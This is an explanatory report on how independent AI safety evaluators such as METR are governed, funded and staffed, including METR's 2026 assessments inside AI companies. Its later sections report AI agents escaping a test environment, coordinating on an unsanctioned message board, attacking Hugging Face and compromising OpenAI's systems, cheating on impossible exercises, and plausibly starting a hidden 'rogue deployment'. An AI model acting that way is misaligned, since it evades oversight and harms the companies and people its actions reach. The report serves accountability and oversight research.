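# How independent AI safety organisations are governed, staffed and funded

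## What makes an AI safety organisation independent

An independent AI safety organisation is one dedicated to AI safety that no AI developer owns or runs. Such organisations test AI models, write standards for testing, investigate incidents or try to design safer systems. Most are young and small. Many work closely with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They do so because their work often requires these companies' models, documents and staff time. Needing a company's cooperation makes it difficult for an organisation to remain free to report unfavourably on it.

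### Why outside bodies exist

Developers do most of the safety testing of their own models. They run evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and then publish a summary of their choosing. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, complained in a keynote that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

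Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, explain why self-grading goes wrong even where everyone is honest. A developer is trying to build capable models, ship them quickly and win customers. The same developer decides whether a model is too risky to ship. Safety teams in that position come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early, and a close-knit team may stop being able to imagine failure at all. Outside testing has already caught things: British and American government institutes found safety problems in models before release, and the developers fixed them. (Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, bodies that would gain from more outside assessment, so they have a stake in the conclusion. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on who makes it.)

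Outsiders can test a public product without anyone's permission, but a company may use its riskiest systems only internally. Public models also have filters, so a harmless answer may come from the filter and reveal little about what the model could do without it. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, therefore requests versions without safety filters or safety training, which only the developer can supply. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually give outsiders access under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the result.

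The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims rest "entirely" on the companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. This slightly overstates the problem, because government institutes also test models, though they too have mostly done so by agreement with the developers. This may be changing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 frontier developers promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. It warns that the promise may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources or if their findings don't influence decisions.

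### Five kinds of body

Evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio test models and examine how developers handle risk. Standards institutes work out what a sound assessment must contain. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage directs, concentrates on audits, in which a third party assesses a company against a stated standard and has enough access to verify its claims. Research laboratories such as LawZero try to design safer AI themselves, so they need money and computing power more than access to developers' confidential information.

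The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members are AI developers, so it is not independent by the definition above. Developers use it to work out shared safety practices, including practices for dealing with outsiders. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member firms arrange such assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the firms considerable discretion.

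State institutes are government offices. Nine countries and the European Union have linked theirs in a network, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The British member, the UK AI Security Institute, considers the science too immature for an outside test to certify a system as safe. Independence therefore gives people a reason to believe a particular finding, but it does not guarantee that a system is safe.

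Some bodies do several of these jobs. Transluce evaluates models and, according to its *Governance* page, also founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. In December 2025 the Forum issued AEF-1, a standard with a checklist for independent evaluations, so the evaluators wrote the rules for their own independence.

### Five questions about independence

A conflict of interest is a financial, personal or career tie that could bias an assessor's judgement. The important word is "could". The tie is a conflict whether or not it ever changes a finding, because readers of the finding have no way to tell. The usual remedies are to disclose the tie, to keep the person away from the decision, or to forbid the tie outright. Five questions bring most such ties to light:

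1. Who appoints the board, and who can remove it?
2. Who pays?
3. Who works there, and where did they come from?
4. What access do companies grant?
5. Who controls publication?

The board matters because it hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the budget. More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which states that no frontier company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, meaning one who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 rules out control by the company under assessment but does not expressly rule out control by its competitor. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November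 2026 and in which Anthropic had invested the year before. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a reader of a harsh Goodfire report on OpenAI would want to know about the stake, and AEF-1 would oblige Goodfire to disclose it if Anthropic still holds it.

The obvious financial worry is payment by the company, and the open letter's signatories would bar any payment that depends on the findings. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, on terms that exclude such payments, and sometimes takes nothing. Free use of a company's models (API credits) is also a payment, though a less visible one. Donations can raise the same worry. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports no 2025 revenue from AI developers as organisations, but 32% of revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations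 without conditions. A rule against company money would not cover that 38%. Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figure. It is hard to say how much such gifts matter, because an employee who donates to an outside watchdog may well want it to be strict.

Personal ties can also affect an organisation's independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes evaluators, developers and a small group of philanthropic funders as one intertwined world, with some of the same people on several boards. AEF-1's checklist covers whether evaluation staff also currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but has no specific prompt for a job that ended last month, a past consultancy or a pending job offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats an author's interests as relevant for 48 months. A conscientious evaluator would read AEF-1's general duty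 to disclose potential conflicts as covering all of these, but could forget one without a prompt. A strict ban on such ties would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, because they learned it at companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between developers and evaluators.

Access determines what an assessor can find out. It may be limited to a login to the finished model or extend to internal documents, training records, interviews and premises. A company can also use access as leverage by not inviting back an assessor whose report it dislikes. The open letter's signatories therefore ask for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering result.

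Some limits on publication are reasonable. A report on biological risks could help someone make a weapon, and companies have trade secrets. The signatories would allow redactions for a limited time and on listed grounds such as security, privacy and intellectual property. SecureBio shows companies its reports in advance so they can mark confidential business information, but does not let them remove unfavourable results. It also tells readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions.

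A hypothetical case shows why the questions need separate answers. Suppose a retired shipowner with no AI investments endows a charity, Harbour Lab, to test models. It takes no money from any developer, and none of its staff has ever worked for one. It signs a contract that gives it early access to a new model but requires the developer's approval for any report. Harbour Lab finds that the model gives dangerous help with hacking. The developer withholds approval, releases the model, and truthfully announces that an independent organisation tested it. Harbour Lab is about as financially independent as it could be, but it fails on publication because the developer can block its reports, and the public would be better informed if it had never been involved.

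### Legal forms

An organisation's legal form determines what duties its directors have, to whom they owe them, and who can sue if they breach them. Most organisations in the field use one of five legal forms.

A US charity has no owners and may not distribute its surplus to insiders. It is called a 501(c)(3) after the section of the tax code that exempts it from income tax. Its directors owe care and loyalty to the organisation and its charitable purpose, and they often choose their own successors. The state attorney general can sue directors for neglecting that purpose, but donors and the public usually cannot. The federal tax authority can withdraw the exemption. This legal form is good at keeping investors out, but enforcement depends on a public official who also oversees many other charities.

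Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity houses a project that is not itself a charity. In the most common arrangement, the project has no separate legal existence, so the sponsor receives the gifts, signs the contracts and employs the staff. The sponsor's directors have legal authority over the project and owe their duties to the sponsor's charitable purpose. The attorney general can enforce those duties. A project may have its own advisory board, but that board has only the powers the sponsor agrees to give it.

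A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that can raise investment from shareholders and pay them dividends. Apollo Research, which began as a charity project, is now a PBC. In Delaware, where many American companies register, a PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, not the people the public benefit is meant to serve. Those who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares between them, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. The duty is legally binding, but its enforcement depends on investors, who will seldom object to a company putting profit first.

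A membership association serves its members' common interests. They pay dues and usually choose the board, whose directors owe their duties to the association. Members can vote directors out or, in some circumstances, sue. Outsiders can do little to hold it accountable except through general law, such as the rules against cartels.

A government directorate is a unit inside a ministry. No board has power over it, and its head is an official who answers through the ministry to a minister. In Britain, Parliament can question the minister and courts can review whether a decision was lawful, but nobody can sue the directorate for drifting from its founding purpose. A new government can also change that purpose. The international network of state institutes, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has dropped "safety" from its name.

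### OpenAI's change of structure

Later founders had OpenAI as a precedent. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 added a for-profit arm that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board controlled both. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for being "not consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Other investors also pressed for Altman's return. Within days he was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were off the board.

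OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, and used it. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) treats what followed as the failure of the nonprofit board model at OpenAI. It seems safer to conclude only that the power to dismiss was not enough against staff and investors who could take their labour and capital elsewhere. A small charity without shares faces pressure from other sources, most likely its donors. Caputo's second observation, which applies more widely, is that the board learned about risks from internal safety groups whose members the chief executive appointed, so it depended for information on the person it was supposed to check.

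Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced the present structure on 28 October 2025 in *Built to benefit everyone*, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the change, adds that the Foundation shares the power to remove directors, though only the Foundation can appoint them. Directors of a PBC ordinarily balance several interests, but the attorneys general secured an exception under which the company's directors may consider only the mission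 on safety and security matters. A committee of the Foundation's board can also halt the release of a model.

On paper, that is more than most safety organisations could hope for from a company, but the two boards have nearly the same members. Only two of the Foundation's eleven directors are not on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a hostile assessment. One of them is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The Foundation also has a large financial stake in the company's success. Its shares and share rights in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes'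 *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve such tensions in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal form. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports some evidence to the contrary: Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no resistance. The campaign also found no public sign that the OpenAI Foundation employs anyone to support this oversight. It could not establish whether the committee knew of earlier containment failures before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

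## METR: an evaluator funded by donations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a Californian non-profit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It aims to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of them. Its best-known result is that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubled about every seven months for six years, according to METR's *Why donate?* page. METR also tests models before release, investigates incidents and reviews companies' risk reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all taken part in its pilot risk assessments. METR needs these companies' cooperation, although it refuses their money.

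### From research project to charity

METR began as ARC Evals, a project that Beth Barnes led inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC was the research organisation of Paul Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation director. Emma Abele started working with Barnes in March 2023 and helped turn the project into a separate non-profit, according to METR's *Emma Abele* page. ARC Evals announced the split in September 2023 and took the name METR that December, according to METR's *Updates* page. In April 2024 Abele moved from president to executive director and Barnes became head of research. Abele has been on leave since February 2025, and by September 2026 Chris Painter, formerly on the policy staff, was president.

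American charities file a yearly tax return that names their officers, directors and best-paid staff. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page summarises the return for 2024. It lists one person, Adam Gleave, simply as "Director". He received no pay and runs FAR.AI, another AI safety non-profit. Everyone else has a job title, so the page does not show how many of the executives also had a vote on the board. At least two people who were executives in 2024 have sat on the board since. METR lists Abele as "Advisor and Board Member", and Bak-Coleman identified the former chief operating officer, Rajiv Dattani, as a director in November 2026.

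Former executives know where to look when something goes wrong, but they may have to judge decisions that they or their friends made. Gleave has no METR salary to protect and knows enough about AI research to challenge a weak method, which a lawyer or retired banker on the board probably couldn't do. But Gleave also heads another safety organisation, and so is likely to know the same people as METR and approach some of the same funders. That makes Gleave a less obvious choice to judge whether METR has grown too close to its own field.

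There appears to be no public information on how METR chooses its directors, how long they serve or who can remove them. If METR follows the usual pattern for a US charity, its directors choose their own successors.

### Who pays, and who may not

METR took in about $13.6 million in 2024 and spent about $8.2 million. Contributions made up 99.7% of its revenue, and the rest was $36,120 in investment income. It earned nothing from selling services. Its net assets at the end of the year equalled that year's $5.4 million surplus, so it apparently began 2024 with no net assets and ended it with enough to cover about eight months of spending at that year's rate.

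METR's first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a scheme housed at the conference organisation TED that brings donors together to fund large projects. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration with the research institute RAND on tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR, more than its total revenue for 2024.

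METR now also lists as supporters the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. It receives some public money too, from the UK AI Security Institute and from the European AI Office, which pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR describes the European contract as a small part of its income.

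METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Rich donors often give through a fund that legally owns the money but follows their advice. Without the words "at the direction of", an employee could use such a fund to get round the rule.

METR used to have a looser rule on donations from AI company employees. METR's *FYI*, a fundraising post from about 2025, said that ordinary employees could donate but senior decision-makers could not, and that such gifts had to stay below half of METR's funding. Transluce, which got 38% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic and OpenAI employees, could have met that limit, but under METR's present rule it would have had to return all of the money.

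METR's current donation rule, as worded, does not cover outside investors or former employees who kept their shares. METR receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that one of the fund's backers is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn has given away a lot of money because he worries about AI, and he may want METR to be as tough as possible. Still, the rule is a bit lopsided, because it rejects $500 from a junior Anthropic engineer but allows grants from a fund backed by an early Anthropic investor.

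The companies also give METR what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the small units of text by which companies measure and charge for the use of their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, so refusing cash while taking tokens worth millions of dollars does not make METR independent.

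That seems partly right. Nobody would expect METR to pay to use a model it is testing, just as nobody would expect an inspector to pay to enter a factory. But METR would have to buy the tokens it uses for general research and engineering if the companies stopped supplying them, so those tokens are a subsidy. Gyges's "millions" is a guess. METR could settle the matter by publishing the dollar value of its free tokens each year, split between testing and general work.

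### Hiring from the same pool as the companies

Pay accounted for about half of METR's spending in 2024. The tax return lists eleven paid officers and staff, some of whom also received money from a related organisation, presumably ARC during the handover. Including that money, the eleven earned between roughly $145,000 and $268,000 each. Barnes, the founder, earned about $248,000, and one member of the technical staff earned more than she did.

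These are large salaries for a charity. METR's explanation is that companies' arguments for the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of how they trained them, and the people who can follow such arguments could work for the companies instead. In the same post, METR says hiring is the main limit on its output and attributes part of the difficulty to "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. On its *Careers* page, METR now promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but companies can also offer shares, which a charity cannot. Someone who chooses METR may give up a fortune, but has no personal stake in a high share price for the company under assessment.

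People still move between METR and the companies it evaluates. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. Another person worked on a METR assessment of Anthropic while discussing a job with the company. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1's checklist misses both cases because it covers only current jobs. METR disclosed the job talks itself, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures.

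The job talks seem the more serious of the two cases, because someone discussing a job with the company could lose it by annoying them, whereas a former employee may feel resentment or loyalty. Keeping the person in job talks off the assessment would have been a stronger remedy than disclosure.

Personal ties have also drawn political attention. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. An Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board soon afterwards. A METR spokesperson replied that the investigation had ended by the time Christiano joined. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been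 small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models.

Staff also leave METR for government, which has few other places to recruit people who understand frontier AI. Michael Chen, who worked on policy at METR, now advises the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services on AI safety incidents, according to his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

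### Rules on conflicts and secrets

METR's conflict of interest policy contains a test for cases like these. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and what the person involved contributed to the assessment. They then imagine publishing this information and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR commits to reducing conflicts where possible and to disclosing any remaining ones in its reports.

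An open question of this kind can cover talks about a job, a marriage or an old friendship, which a fixed list of forbidden ties might leave out. But METR's own staff have to guess what an outsider would think, and they work among colleagues for whom such ties are normal. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some company staff. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside from assessing Anthropic, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. This would cost little compared with METR's budget, and actual outsiders would then judge the conflicts.

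Working with companies also requires secrecy. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know an unreleased model's abilities, when it is evaluated or which developer made it. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even in conversations where everyone knows what it is. Only they can see the model's answers, and they keep a secret copy of the testing code. METR shares its own methods and tasks more freely and eventually publishes much of that work.

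New staff practise answering mock questions from a colleague. The policy warns them about small slips, such as a revealing calendar entry on a meeting-room display, a bet on a prediction market, or a truthful "no, we don't have access to that model", which lets a listener work out by elimination which models METR does have access to. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. It also reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

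Companies would be unlikely to show METR an unreleased model without rules like these, but the rules limit what the people who know most about a company can say about it. Staff may not use non-public information to comment on a company, except in METR's official publications. They may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks some component, but should avoid saying that no company is close to a given capability, because a listener could take it as inside knowledge. The levels also cover METR's relationships with companies and its funding, so some facts that bear on its independence may be confidential.

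An evaluator that needs AI companies to trust it has a reason to withhold criticism even when its contracts allow it. Barnes has written that many researchers, herself included, felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies beyond a small number of trusted people, and that confidentiality agreements were among the biggest reasons. A non-disparagement agreement she had signed probably affected her too, less because she feared a penalty than because she wanted companies to trust her with secrets.

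### Capability thresholds: from proposal to company policy

METR has probably influenced companies most through an idea about when they should strengthen their safeguards. A developer first names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and decides what protections a model with that ability would need. It then tests its models as they improve. If one gets close to having that ability, the developer must have the protections ready or hold the model back. The idea appeals partly because people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do if a test detects it.

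In September 2023, METR set out the basic components of what it called "responsible scaling policies". The first company policy appeared the same month, and the number later reached twelve. By February 2025, METR's list of companies with published policies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* credits METR with introducing the concept in 2023, while its careers page says it "helped propose" such policies.

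Companies adopted these policies voluntarily, though, and each company runs most of the tests itself and can rewrite its own policy. An early METR comparison of three policies found that all three companies intended to "explore" accountability mechanisms such as oversight by third parties or boards, which commits them to very little. The policies also allowed for updates as the science improved, which can loosen a policy as well as tighten it. OpenAI's revision of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. The same revision dropped persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities that the policy tracks. The clause about competitors undermines the original idea more, because a threshold is supposed to depend on what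 the model can do, and this clause makes it depend partly on competitors' safeguards.

In January 2025, METR argued that testing models before public release is not an adequate framework for managing risk, because a model can be dangerous while only the company's own staff are using it. A policy that requires safeguards only at release would not cover that period.

METR's position is also awkward. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that it has continued to help companies develop these policies, and METR also reviews companies' risk reports. Financial auditors generally may not audit controls they helped design, because they would be assessing their own work. METR once responded to the comparison by writing that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. That was a fair answer for a research group running pilots, but it gets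 harder to rely on as companies and journalists come to treat METR's assessments as a check on the industry.

### Does charity money bring its own dependence?

METR refuses company money, so it relies on philanthropy, and much of the philanthropy in AI safety comes from a few people. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient has provided about $336 million, or 30–40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research since 2017. This estimate is unreliable because the article later contradicts it, giving the same $336 million as Coefficient's total for all causes since 2011. There is much less doubt that Coefficient is the dominant funder, and Coefficient itself has said that the field needs more funders.

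Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI, shows how much an organisation's income can vary when its funding is concentrated. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, and it lived on its savings. Its tax return doesn't give the reason, but a large grant may have ended. By September 2026 it was running on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). An organisation with such uneven income would find it hard to risk offending its main funder.

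Critics add that the funders have ties to the companies. Gyges points out that Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's co-founder and former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has worked at Anthropic since January 2025. Stan reports that the next wave of safety funding depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. If so, a finding that hurt a company's share price could also reduce the money available to evaluators, and evaluators could recognise this without being told.

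There is little evidence that such ties soften findings. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient's grants. It also describes SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices and whose main funder is Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor. SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times but has consistently ranked it first. That ranking may reflect bias, or it may be correct. Bak-Coleman would say that this misses the point, because the public would distrust inspectors of oil companies if oil investors paid them, however honest the inspectors were.

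METR replies that it relies on "a wide range of independent donors", and its list of supporters partly supports this. ARC received about $1.5 million in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, but METR's current list does not name Coefficient. The list does include Pew and Packard, foundations whose money came from oil and computer hardware and which did not grow out of the AI safety movement. Gyges claims that $10 million of Coefficient's money still reached METR through a RAND programme, but concedes that there is no proof anyone planned this.

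METR's list of donors does not show how much each one gives, so Pew might supply a fifth of METR's budget or a hundredth. METR could mostly solve this by publishing the share of its funding that comes from its largest donors, as Transluce does for the share that comes from employees of AI companies. METR also needs access to unreleased models, which donors cannot provide. AI companies grant this access voluntarily and can withdraw it.

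## METR's 2026 assessments inside AI companies

METR's earliest tests of unreleased models gave the public little to rely on. In its 2024 statement *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR denied being an auditor and described its work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release. OpenAI did not let the testers fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary use doesn't reveal), and they never had access to the version OpenAI released.

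By 2026, METR's staff were working on companies' premises and reading the private reasoning of unreleased models, but they still needed an invitation, and each invitation had terms. METR published the results of three such engagements in May, August and November 2026, and the companies kept a different set of powers in each.

### What METR asks for

The company under assessment can usually redact non-public information before publication. In return, METR now asks for the right to disclose whether the company redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This disclosure goes at the top of the report.

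If a company removed the one experiment that persuaded METR a model was dangerous, and METR didn't disclose the removal, readers might dismiss its conclusion as weakly supported. Disclosing it lets readers know that METR had better evidence than it could show them. They still can't judge that evidence, but they can ask the company why it is secret.

METR negotiated these terms with the companies. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped it structure and negotiate the agreements for its May assessment. A company that dislikes the terms can refuse to sign.

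### The Frontier Risk Report, May 2026

METR's first Frontier Risk Report assessed the risk that AI agents built by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would deliberately cause harm inside those companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to specific non-public information, such as how they used those models internally. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

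The Frontier Risk Report put into practice METR's earlier argument against relying on pre-release tests. METR examined the models that companies were using internally, including any they did not plan to sell, and how the companies monitored those models.

METR tested the models with access to their chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers or acts. It also reviewed the companies' non-public evidence about whether they could detect and stop a misbehaving agent, then wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary, each company could approve which non-public evidence METR used in the public version. The companies did not get editorial control over METR's analysis.

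Private reports let a company correct factual mistakes before they spread, and let METR describe a weakness in detail without revealing it to attackers. But the company also learns how bad its results are before it decides what evidence to release. It could approve the reassuring evidence and withhold the rest, and METR would then have to write its conclusion without referring to what was withheld.

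The pilot also let companies leave without METR naming them. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, since none had done anything like it before and each could worry about being the only one to look bad. But it also means that readers see only the companies that stayed. There is no public evidence that a fifth company joined, received an alarming private report and left, but if one had, the list of participants would still show the same four names.

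METR could reduce the problem by stating in every such report how many companies started and how many finished. There are so few frontier developers that people might guess which ones had left, which would weaken the promise of anonymity. Publishing the numbers seems worth that risk, because a company's decision to leave after seeing its results may be more informative than anything in the public report.

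### The Hugging Face investigation, August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking exercises when the agents escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR for the work and has since appeared on its staff list. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with each other on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

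The day before METR reached its agreement with OpenAI, it published its view of what an investigation like this needs. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For a more thorough investigation, they would also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed.

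OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation. The investigators had seven questions to answer, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the hacking exercises themselves contributed. The first six closely resembled questions on METR's list, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The seventh question was reasonable but also convenient for OpenAI, because a "yes" would mean the test partly explained what happened. The investigators found that the exercises did contribute, because many were accidentally impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

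Three of METR's proposed topics did not make it into the agreement:

- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could address it
- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances

The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence, which are the topics that matter most for predicting the next incident.

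OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The end date made sense for an investigation of Hugging Face, which cut off the agents' access that day. But the dates excluded the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards during training in May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had already disclosed. The scope also excluded whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else, which would presumably have mattered to other companies.

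#### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. The investigators started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a private report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August, and then for two more after they pointed out in a second report that the data was still incomplete. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied a larger set, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. In total, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

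The extra visits changed the findings substantially. For example, the investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the activity. A report written after the planned two days would have contained that error and probably others. OpenAI deserves credit for granting the additional access, but the investigators depended on OpenAI's decision to get it.

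To check whether they were missing much, the investigators also took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity there. Such a check is valuable because it does not depend on the company's assurance that it has handed over everything. However, it could not cover activity that was never on the board, and the investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems to look for more.

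They also couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved, so they couldn't try to reproduce the behaviour. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have caught it if it had. They estimate they used about $400,000 of free API credits in six days.

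#### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but that it could redact any other non-public information. The private report contained over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public report to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

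OpenAI's feedback on the draft was not limited to confidential information. In response, the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Journalists and academics also make such changes when a subject reads a draft, and the corrections may well have improved the report. But emphasis affects what readers remember, and readers can't compare the report with the earlier draft.

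OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. The investigators had not seen it, and checking its claims was outside their scope. The report accurately described their work as a third-party assessment of model behaviour that had informed OpenAI's own analysis. A casual reader could still take the two reports together as independent confirmation of OpenAI's whole account, including its explanation of why the safeguards failed. In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) drew attention to what OpenAI still had not disclosed.

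### Research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026

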